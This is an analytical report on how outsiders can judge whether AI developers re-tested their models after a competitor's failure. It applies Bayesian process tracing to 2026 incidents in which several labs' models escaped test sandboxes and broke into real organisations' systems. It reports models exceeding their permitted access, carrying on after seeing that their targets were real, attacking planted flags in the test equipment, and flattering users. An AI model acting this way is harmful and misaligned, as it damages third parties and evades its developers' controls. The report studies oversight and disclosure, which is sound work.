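# Inferring from public records whether AI developers re-tested after other developers' model failures

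## What counts as re-testing, and what counts as evidence of it

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish a safety assessment when they release one. Most call it a system card, though some call it a model card, and it describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. The model then stays in use, often for months, and in that time a competitor's model may fail in public in a way that nobody had tested for. The first model and its system card have not changed, and anyone who relies on that model will want to know whether its developer has since checked it for the same fault.

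A *peer failure* is a publicly known failure of one developer's model that could also affect another developer's models. A *standing model* is a model already in use and unchanged since its last published safety assessment. A *re-test* is a new test, run because of a peer failure, to check whether a developer's own model has the same fault. Outsiders hardly ever see a re-test happen, so they have to infer it from what companies publish, what employees let slip, what courts obtain and what independent testers find. Most of the difficulty is in judging how strong each kind of evidence is.

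### Why the answer matters

A system card records what its developer thought to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release cover the failures developers anticipate, under controlled conditions, and that real use can turn up others. When one of these other failures appears in one developer's model, a reader has reason to trust a second developer's model a little less, even though the second model hasn't changed.

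How much a reader can infer about one developer's model from another's failure depends on what the two models have in common. They may have a lot in common. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "universal flaws", which can affect many general-purpose systems at once. But the cause may also be specific to the first developer, such as a badly configured test environment, in which case a reader can infer little about other developers' models. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public reports about failures of AI agents (systems that act through software tools), separately records the harm that occurred, the capability demonstrated and the AI's causal role. Separating these also helps when deciding whether a failure could carry over to another model.

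There is no settled practice for revising an assessment after release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how developers should update one after deployment as a question that still needed research. A re-test is about the most direct update available, because its result either restores the confidence lost after the peer failure or shows that the loss was justified.

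### Five responses that look alike

Suppose developer A discloses that its coding agent deleted a customer's backups and then reported success. Developer B has offered a similar agent since March. B can respond in five ways that are easy to confuse, partly because one announcement can contain several of them.

B can re-test by building a task with backups that the agent could delete, running the March model on it a few hundred times, and counting how often it deletes them. Of B's possible responses, only this one measures what the model customers use today would do under the conditions of A's failure.

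B can search its records of past tests and customer sessions for deletions that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a *retrospective review*, covering 141,006 test runs. Unlike a re-test, a review can draw on situations that no tester would have thought to set up, and a confirmed hit proves that the failure has happened. An empty result is weaker evidence, because it covers only situations that arose and only as far as the developer kept the records. Sidhu and colleagues list what investigators need, including how users interacted with the system, what actions agents took and how tasks or permissions changed. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure is for service incidents in general and may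 not apply to misbehaving agents, but it is a reason to ask whether reviewers read the transcripts or only looked at what the monitors had already flagged.

B can write a test for deleted backups and add it to the set for the model due in the autumn. The autumn system card will then contain a result for that model. The March model may well stay on sale, but nobody will have tested it for this failure unless B also ran the new test on it for comparison.

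B can skip testing and make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything. In the first day or two, this may be the most responsible course, and it may protect more people than two weeks of careful testing. But it does not establish whether the model has the tendency, or whether the confirmation step works in every product customers use to reach the model.

Or B can simply comment. In April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a fuller report was coming. A week later there was still no model card. This was an ordinary launch, not a response to another developer's failure, but a developer could make the same kind of statement after one. A longer text can give just as little information. Irregular, a company that supplies test environments to AI developers, published "key findings" after models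 had broken into real computer systems during its tests. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents.

### The chain of claims

To reconstruct B's response to A's failure, an outsider needs separate evidence for each step in a sequence: B knew of the failure, B tested its own model, the test gave a result, and B changed something because of it.

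B's knowledge of A's failure is the easiest thing to show, but it is the weakest evidence that B re-tested. A peer failure is public by definition, so B's staff will nearly always have heard of it. It is less certain that they knew enough to reproduce it, since A may not have published the exact task, tools or permissions. Private reports do not reliably supply these details. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of flaws do not share them with others by default, so whoever discovers a flaw has to notify each affected developer separately.

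Evidence that B ran a test does not show what the result was, and a clean result may come from the wrong version of the model or from too few runs to mean much. A visible change in the product does not show that B tested, because B may have added the confirmation step without testing anything. Nor does an unchanged product show that B skipped the test. If B tested the March model and found nothing wrong, it had nothing to fix.

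The definition of a re-test includes a causal claim, expressed by the word "because", and timing alone is poor evidence for it. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, describes how social scientists work out what happened in a single case from the traces it left. He separates the claims that one event took place, that another followed, and that the first caused the second. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' securities filings, found that companies began to disclose types of AI risk together after the release of ChatGPT, rather than following the companies that had disclosed them first. Two developers who revise their documents in the same month may likewise be reacting to something else rather than to each other.

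The wording of a revision can show what prompted it, even when the timing alone can't. *Whose Risks Count?* classes Tesla's July 2022 filing as a revision specific to an incident because it named the company's Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash. It classes Meta's February 2024 revision, which followed an EU fine over personalised advertising, as unspecific. A reader can connect Tesla's revision to the crash from the text, but can connect Meta's to the fine only by its date. Both companies were responding to their own problems, and the link would probably be even harder to find if the problem were a competitor's.

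### What a complete public trace would contain

A developer that wanted to leave no room for guessing would publish seven things.

| Item | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | Whether the developer was responding to the peer failure or running a test it had already planned |
| Dates | Whether the test came after the failure became known |
| Model versions | Whether the test covered the model that customers use now |
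| Method | Whether the test recreated the conditions of the failure, or searched old records instead |
| Number of runs | How rare a fault the test could have missed |
| Result | Whether the fault appeared, and how often |
| Action taken | Whether customers are still exposed |

The row on versions matters because, as developers told Longpre and colleagues, they need to know the model, version, access channel and user's location to fix a flaw, while most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. An announcement that a company "tested Claude" would leave out most of these details.

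The number of runs matters because these faults can be very rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among its 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a search of 1,000 runs would find none about 96% of the time, assuming the runs are independent (they were not quite, since four of the six affected the same organisation). METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, announced at the end of August that an "initial scan" of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. METR deserves credit for looking and reporting the result, but the notice didn't give a run count, model versions or a method, so readers cannot do the same calculation for its scan.

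### How much a fragment is worth

Complete traces are rare, so a reader needs some way to say how far a partial one should shift an opinion. The *likelihood ratio* does this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence, E, is if the developer re-tested than if it did not:

likelihood ratio = P(E | re-tested) / P(E | did not re-test)

Here P(E | re-tested) is the probability of seeing E if the developer re-tested. A ratio above 1 favours a re-test, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. Multiplying the prior odds of a re-test by the ratio gives the updated odds.

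Suppose B's changelog (its published list of what changed between versions) announces the new confirmation step two weeks after A's disclosure. To use invented numbers, such an entry might have a 30% chance of appearing if B re-tested and a 5% chance if B did nothing about A's failure. The entry is then six times as likely if B re-tested, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the odds at 6 to 1 in favour of a re-test, a probability of about 86%.

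This is too generous. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, point out that a claim can be false in many ways, so one has to name the concrete alternatives before putting a probability on the evidence. In their example, a suspect's glove at a crime scene is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. In B's case, the comparable alternative is that B added a safeguard without testing. The changelog entry might have had a 60% chance of appearing if so, which makes the ratio between a re-test and a safeguard alone 0.5, and the entry then favors the safeguard alone. A reader who began with one third on each of the three possibilities would end with 32% on a re-test, 63% on a safeguard alone and 5% on nothing. The entry nearly rules out that B did nothing,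 but it barely changes the probability that B re-tested.

Fairfield and Charman also advise treating the fact that a source said something as the evidence, separate from whether what it said is true. When a spokesperson assures reporters that the company has tested its models, the reader should ask how likely the spokesperson would be to say this if there had been no re-test. A vague assurance would probably still be quite likely. A false statement with a date, a version and a run count would be much riskier to make, so a specific statement deserves more weight. Each new item should also be judged in light of those already counted, so five articles that quote one spokesperson are worth barely more than one.

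They also suggest expressing the result in decibels, as for sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. They would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, which is a ratio of 1,000. The changelog entry comes to about 8 at most. They concede that such numbers are fairly arbitrary when the evidence is qualitative. Other methodologists have doubted whether the approach is worth the effort, a criticism Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) reject in *Understanding Bayesianism*. The arithmetic is useful here mainly because it makes readers state which alternative to a re-test they are considering.

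### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing has an older, non-numerical vocabulary that includes the *hoop test*, which looks for evidence that must be present if a claim is true. Failing the test rules the claim out, while passing only keeps it possible. If B says that it re-tested its March model after A's disclosure, the test must be dated after the disclosure and must have used the March version, so a result from February fails however good the test was.

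Passing a hoop test can still support the claim that B re-tested. Mahoney ties the value of a pass to how unusual the required condition is. Every developer's staff would have heard the news and had access to their own model, so showing this for B adds little. But re-testing an unusual failure requires an unusual test set-up. If a former employee recalls colleagues building one in the week after the disclosure, B has met a condition that few companies would meet by chance.

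Hoop tests are of limited use here because the traces a re-test is bound to leave, such as run logs and transcripts, stay inside the company. An outsider therefore has almost nothing to check if the claim is only that "B re-tested". A claim that includes a date and a version could fail a check, so it is better evidence when it passes.

A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. Mahoney's example is the mass of records about Abraham Lincoln, which nobody could explain if Lincoln had never lived. For a re-test, it would be an internal log of runs on the March model, made after A's disclosure and with A's failure recorded as the reason, or a published result with the same details. Both tests can be expressed as likelihood ratios, close to zero for missing hoop evidence and very large for a smoking gun. Fairfield and Charman would drop the names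 because they hold that confirmation is always a matter of degree. Mahoney partly agrees, since he allows that either test becomes merely suggestive when the rule behind it holds usually but not always. This report keeps the names as a quick way to sort evidence before estimating ratios.

The lack of a smoking gun does not disprove a claim. According to Mahoney, it weakens the claim in proportion to how common such evidence normally is, and there is some indication that it is uncommon. Of the 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, only 23 led the company involved to revise its securities filings in a way specific to the incident. Securities filings differ from system cards, so the comparison is rough. But if companies so rarely put their own incidents into these filings, the lack of a published re-test prompted by another developer's incident is weak evidence that no re-test took place.

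## The 2026 test breaches: who checked, who spoke and when

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests run with the same supplier, Irregular. Anthropic did so first, followed by OpenAI, Meta and finally Google, seven weeks after Anthropic. Much of what was private in July has since become public, so readers can compare what an outsider could reasonably have believed at each date with what had happened.

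The peer failure that set off these events was a different breach. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a security incident during its own testing had affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems, along with parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

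### Anthropic's July review

OpenAI's disclosure raised the question of whether Claude had also ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Two days later, on Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It found suspicious ones that day and stopped all such testing. By Friday it had identified three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It published its findings on Thursday 30 July.

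Anthropic said its review covered the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The six runs that led to a breach involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic encouraged other AI laboratories to do similar reviews and said it was talking to METR about an independent one.

This comes close to a complete public trace. Anthropic gave the trigger, the dates, the models, the number of runs and the result, and outlined the method. The causal link is unusually well supported because Anthropic stated it outright and repeated it a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic called the review "proactive", but by saying that a competitor's bad news prompted it, the company also conceded that its own monitoring had not. The Office of Representative Casar made this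 point in a letter to the company, writing that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A company would have little reason to invent an admission that reflects poorly on it, so this one deserves more weight than a general assurance.

Anthropic's review found that Claude had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed environment. Anthropic called the two cases "quite different". The review worked because Anthropic had searched for any internet access from a test that was supposed to have none, rather than for the particular route OpenAI's models took. If it had searched only for escapes like theirs, it could have truthfully reported finding none and missed what Claude had done.

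Re-tests followed the search of old transcripts, which was not itself a re-test. For its post of 31 August, Anthropic had trained a model in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then placed it in simulations that drew partly on the Hugging Face breach. It ran the same simulations on several of its publicly available models and reported that none misbehaved to the same degree. This counts as a re-test, though it was a by-product of research on another question, and the standard was low because Anthropic had trained the comparison model to misbehave. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing details of its incident, which is slight evidence that developers need such details to reproduce a competitor's failure.

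The second set of results, which Anthropic reported on 9 September, was less reassuring. It came from tests that recreated elements of Anthropic's own incidents and of those at other companies. In the test modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warned against reading too much into these rates, because the models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

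### What the July review missed

The same September post disclosed a fourth incident that the July review had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To move quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and discovered the incident when it scanned them. Anthropic therefore caught the error because it was preparing for an outside review, before METR had examined anything.

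Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. The wider search included training environments, logs from subsidiary agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The total is now seven runs, and the earliest incident is three months older than Anthropic had thought in July.

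A search that finds nothing can therefore mislead even when it covers many runs. The count of 141,006 runs left out some that were at risk, though it appeared complete. The first search missed one of the four incidents. Four is far too few to estimate an error rate, but a developer with only one such incident, using the same method, might well have missed it and announced in good faith that it had found nothing.

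According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, the January incident went undetected until August. If so, Anthropic knew of it for at least nine days before telling the public. During that time, on 31 August, it published a long post on its security efforts that recalled the three incidents reported in July but did not mention the one from January. It may have been waiting until it had notified the affected parties, which it says it has done. Still, the post would have given readers the wrong number of incidents in Irregular's tests, even though Anthropic was the developer that had disclosed the most.

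Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends), because Claude had believed everything it encountered was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now faulted the models themselves for favouring evidence that justified continuing and for being reckless about harm in pursuit of a task. The July post had also singled out the internal research model for stopping once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from points along the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

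### OpenAI and Meta hear from their supplier

In an update on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported two incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. In one, an OpenAI model exploited a real website during a test that Irregular ran. The other occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI learned of the first from Irregular on 29 July and of the second from the institute on 3 August, not by searching its own records.

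Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, two days before Irregular told OpenAI. Irregular says in its mid-August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that it worked on the issue with one of its customers, then disabled the affected test and reviewed all relevant logs. That customer was very probably Anthropic. If so, the dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, which prompted Irregular's, and OpenAI learned from that second review of a breach of its own.

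OpenAI promised to review its procedures for third-party testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and monitors it, but it did not announce a search of past runs with outside testers in the update. It had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach. However, investigating a known incident does not establish whether there are others. Although OpenAI was candid in July, CNA's report notes that rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a host of other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it at the start of September.

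In its 4 August update, OpenAI wrote that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving "other labs". The plural implied at least one lab besides Anthropic, which was the only other developer known at that point to have had trouble in Irregular's tests. This detail seems to have received less attention than it deserved.

Meta confirmed an incident the next day. Pardesi and Dey of Reuters quote its statement that a model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. The statement did not identify the model, but The Information, a technology news site, citing sources, named it as Muse Spark 1.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* includes a fuller comment from Meta, which said that Irregular had notified it of the incident and that it was investigating.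 Meta said it would issue a "full retrospective" once it had the facts, but gave no date.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made their admissions within a week. OpenAI and Meta had both just heard from the same supplier, which explains the timing more simply than the view of Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the timing meant either a stunt or a lack of attention during testing, and he may have been right about the attention. The dates could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI and Meta had followed Anthropic's example and searched their records.

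### Irregular's statements and Google's silence

Irregular knew more than it told the public. In its first comment, a post on X quoted in Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), it said only that the risks would require closer cooperation across the AI industry. In the week of Meta's statement, a reporter asked Irregular whether the three named companies were the only ones affected. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson answered that the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details".

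The mid-August post was worse than a refusal because its opening summary was misleading. The post is undated but probably came out on 14 August, since The Record places it on a Friday and Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, covered it on Monday 17 August. In the summary, Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers". Three customers had commented, so a reader would naturally conclude that only three were relevant, but Google had said nothing. Further down, Irregular wrote that it had waited to let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. This second version was accurate, but few people would compare the two.

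On Friday 18 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed it the same day. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the cause was the same as in the earlier cases and that it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google confirmed that timing. Google had therefore known for about seven weeks when the story appeared. OpenAI went public six days after Irregular's notice, and Anthropic did so six days after identifying its incidents.

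Google had not spoken publicly about the incidents because it did not believe they required disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Reports differ on why it believed this. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Google argued that its safety checks had worked as intended. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's story, gives the reason that the models had done no damage to the companies. Both reports paraphrase Google's position, and both may be fair.

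Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson said that it had notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. That counts in Google's favour, because they had the most immediate need to know. Its silence was towards the public, including customers deciding how far to trust Gemini as an agent and anyone trying to work out whether the problem extended beyond three developers.

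The argument about safety checks depends heavily on the model having stopped in all three cases, which Adkins stressed. Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution, because its internal research model had also stopped by itself. Anthropic cited this as encouraging until it re-ran the situation and found that the model usually kept going. Gemini may well be more reliable, and three stops are better evidence than one. But a developer learns how often a model stops by running the same situation many times, and Google's reported statements do not mention such a test.

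### Where the accounts differ

The sources disagree most clearly about the dates. Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents happened in May, which is right for Google. TechRadar also gives May for Google, but it dates the other developers' incidents to early July and suggests that Gemini's may have been the earliest. Gemini's was not the earliest, because Anthropic reported incidents from April and later reported one from January. The July date may come from the separate Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said when Irregular notified it, but not when the run took place.

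Sources also disagree on how many incidents there were. Irregular says all the disclosures concern one issue that originated in "a single evaluation scenario", and are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents occurred in a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. Anthropic's version is better supported because Anthropic describes the scenarios separately, while Irregular examines only one in detail in its post.

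Sources disagree about who notified whom and whether the Hugging Face breach was connected with Irregular. Constantin reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but Anthropic says that it found its own incidents and told Irregular. Antena 3 says Irregular reported to Google after discovering that OpenAI's model had entered Hugging Face, and lists that breach among those connected with Irregular. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face tests as internal and treats the Irregular incident as separate. On both points, the companies' own dated accounts are more reliable than summaries written seven weeks later.

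Meta attributed the open connection to Irregular alone, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its supplier. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not been fully aligned on procedures and safeguards for the tests, which typically did have internet access. If the supplier made a single technical error, the damage should be visible in its own logs, but if each developer had its own misunderstanding with the supplier, each has reason to check what else it misunderstood, including with other suppliers.

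### Searching and hearing from a supplier

Of the four developers, only Anthropic has described searching its own records for this kind of failure. OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of their Irregular incidents from Irregular. Meta said it was investigating, which could range from reading one transcript to reviewing every test it has run. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. Either company may have done a full review privately, but their statements do not establish that.

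The distinction matters because Irregular's logs cover only its own environments, not a developer's internal tests or tests by other outside firms. Anthropic checked its recent internal tests in August and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. A developer that waited to hear from Irregular would not have found misconfigurations like these.

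A supplier's fix can also make a developer's own check look unnecessary. Semafor reported in early August that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This protected outsiders from all its customers' models, whether or not the customers had checked anything themselves. Constantin draws the natural conclusion that one misconfigured test environment is more a problem of managing suppliers than of models. Irregular wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour.

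Anthropic held roughly that view in July and had largely abandoned it by September. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some of them carried on after seeing evidence that the systems were real. Only a test of the model can measure that tendency, so a supplier's notice is no substitute. Anthropic's results give the other three developers a specific reason to test for the same fault, though they do not prove that Gemini, Muse Spark or OpenAI's models share it.

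More detail may come from Irregular and METR. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely, though The Record noted that it gave no publication date. METR has signed an agreement to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question. Anthropic was still planning this on 31 August and announced the agreement on 9 September. The initial term is eight weeks, so it would end in late October or early November unless they extend it.

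Irregular's confirmation covers four developers and doesn't establish anything about xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or the Chinese developers. Developers that never used Irregular could still have searched their own records after 21 July, and Anthropic's appeal for similar reviews applied equally to them.

### What an outsider could have concluded at each date

The table shows what a careful reader could have concluded from the public record on each of three dates. The last column gives what has emerged since or remains unresolved.

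| Developer | 1 August | 10 August | 20 September | Now known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents | As on 1 August, with no sign that the search was incomplete | Searched twice, because the first search missed an incident; also re-tested newer models | The missed incident dates from January; METR is to investigate all four |
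| OpenAI | Was investigating the Hugging Face breach; no sign of trouble in Irregular's tests | Learned of two more incidents from outside testers | As on 10 August, but had also kept quiet about its agents' activity on other websites | Irregular had told it on 29 July, so it already knew on 1 August |
| Meta | No evidence either way | Learned of one incident from Irregular and was investigating | Promised a full account; its August statement does not describe a wider search | Irregular says it told all relevant developers in late July |
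| Google | No evidence either way | No evidence about Google itself, but Irregular would not rule out other affected customers | Had known of three breaches since late July and saw no need to announce them | Whether it searched its own records is still unclear |

As of 1 August, OpenAI, Meta and Google had said nothing about Irregular's tests, although by Irregular's account all three already knew. A reader who took a developer's silence to mean either that it had checked and found nothing or that it hadn't checked would have been wrong about all three, because someone else had checked and found something. Any list of explanations for a developer's silence after a peer's failure should include that possibility.

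Google's row is the hardest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader in early August thought there was a 50% chance that a Google model had broken out during Irregular's tests. Suppose also that Irregular had a 90% chance of refusing to rule out that other customers were affected if Google was, and a 40% chance if Google wasn't, since companies often refuse to discuss clients. The refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and would raise that probability from 50% to 69%.

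Irregular's mid-August post then referred to comments from all relevant customers. A reader might have put the chance of Irregular writing that at 60% if Google was unaffected, but only 10% if Google was affected and had not yet spoken, because the statement would then be false. That one-to-six ratio lowers the probability that Google was affected to 27%. The reader has weighed the evidence sensibly, but the estimate is now further from the truth than it was at the start.

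A reader who had noticed the second phrase, "some of the relevant parties", would have trusted the first phrase less. Raising the 10% to 30% gives a final probability of 53%, roughly where the reader began. Neither figure bears on whether Google had tested Gemini for the fault. In August, the public record contained no evidence for updating an estimate of that, and Google's confirmation in September added only that it had heard from Irregular.

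## System cards: what a new test in a launch document shows

Developers usually publish a system card on or near the day they launch a model. Their own staff write it, choose the tests and decide which results to include, though outside firms often contribute some results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports how often Astra gives unsafe answers, how well it resists attempts to talk it out of its refusals, how many factual errors it makes and how it behaves as an agent. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied one set of results, from 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Cards can be very long. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi counted 244 pages in the card for a model that Anthropic released only six weeks after the previous one.

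A system card reports mainly on the new model, so it provides little evidence of whether the developer re-tested an existing one. Cards are more useful for learning whether a failure in another developer's model changed what developers test for.

### Where a standing model can appear in a card

Most cards compare the new model with one or two older ones. Any test of a model already in use will probably appear in these comparisons.

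The Astra card, for example, describes a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach. The test uses some of the hardest exercises from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no legitimate reason to search. At the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise legitimately 1.3% of the time.

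Sol's users learned something important about their model from another model's launch document. This would be close to a published re-test if another developer's failure had prompted it, but the failure was OpenAI's own. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models than the ones it assessed at their launch, so the Sol in this test may differ from the Sol in its original card. OpenAI also ran the test without the model's normal safeguards. The 55.4% therefore measures the model's tendency on very hard tasks, and is weak evidence of how often a customer would see such an attack.

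Developers also have a commercial reason to choose comparisons that make the new model look good. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon compares it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and thezvi argues in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google chose between them so that Argon always won. If other developers do the same, they are most likely to publish a bad result for a model already in use once they have a better one to sell. They might never publish the results of an old model that did as well as the new one.

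Developers sometimes state in a system card that they did not run a test. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not rerun its safety tests on the "pro" setting because the results for the ordinary setting were a good enough guide. Anthropic skipped some manual tests of Claude Opus 4.8, giving as its reason that a more capable model, Claude Mythos, already existed. thezvi found this choice understandable but disliked it as a habit. Such statements are unusually useful to outsiders because they establish that a test was not run and give the reason.

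A card can also change after publication, though the changes are often small. The log at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gained a section on an additional benchmark and a correction about training data. OpenAI made a larger change on 22 September, 19 days after Astra's launch, when it added the model's results on updated versions of its alignment tests. The card's log gives no outside event as the reason. Such additions seem to be uncommon. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documents of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and concluded that developers rarely update the documentation even after major changes to a model.

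### How to test whether a failure changed the cards

To find out whether a failure in one developer's model changed what other developers report, a researcher can compare system cards published before and after the failure. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the date on which the failure became public, and take a window of equal length on each side, say six months. Cards take time to prepare, so treat those from the first few weeks separately.
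2. List every launch in the window by every developer except the one whose model failed. Include launches that had no card.
3. Code each card for the topic. Mamirov and colleagues used three grades: detailed, mentioned only and absent. Search by meaning and not by keyword, because developers label the same material differently. The 100 cards in their sample had 947 distinct section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them.
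4. Go further back, to see whether the topic was already present or already becoming more common. Compare each developer with its own earlier cards, since some write much fuller ones than others.
5. Code an unrelated topic in the same way. If cards are getting longer, almost every topic will become more common, whatever has happened in the news.
6. Look for a stated cause, and check whether the developer ran the new test on any model already in use.

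The fifth step needs a topic that the failure could not have affected. If the failure involved flattery, emotional dependence on chatbots would be a poor choice, because the same news might have led developers to test for both. The safety of answers about images would be a better choice.

Suppose the share of system cards covering the isolation of test environments rose from 3 in 10 before a failure to 8 in 10 afterwards, while the share covering image safety rose from 4 in 10 to 7 in 10. The first topic gained 50 percentage points and the second 30, leaving 20 points that the general growth of cards does not explain. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that coverage of both topics would have grown equally without the failure, which nobody can check directly.

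A twenty-point difference also amounts to only two cards. A single developer that launched two models in the autumn could account for both, so it is safer to count developers than cards, although that makes the sample even smaller. With perhaps six or eight developers to study, the counts are more useful for ruling out a bad inference than for supporting a good one, and the wording of the cards will usually matter more than the counts.

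### Sycophancy after April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI announced the withdrawal on 29 April, which serves as the failure date.

OpenAI admitted in early May 2025 that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for sycophancy. Mamirov and colleagues record that its GPT-5 system card, published that August, included sycophancy evaluations. The admission explains why OpenAI added them, but because the failure was OpenAI's own, this is not evidence of how its competitors responded.

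Anthropic's researchers published measurements of sycophancy in 2022 and a longer study of it in 2023, so Anthropic did not invent its sycophancy test in response to the failure. A simple count of later system cards that mention sycophancy could suggest otherwise, because it would include two of Anthropic's. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, dated 22 May 2025, lists sycophancy among the behaviours its alignment assessment looked for, and the card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers it too. The May card also appeared only 23 days after the withdrawal, which leaves little time to plan, run and write up new work.

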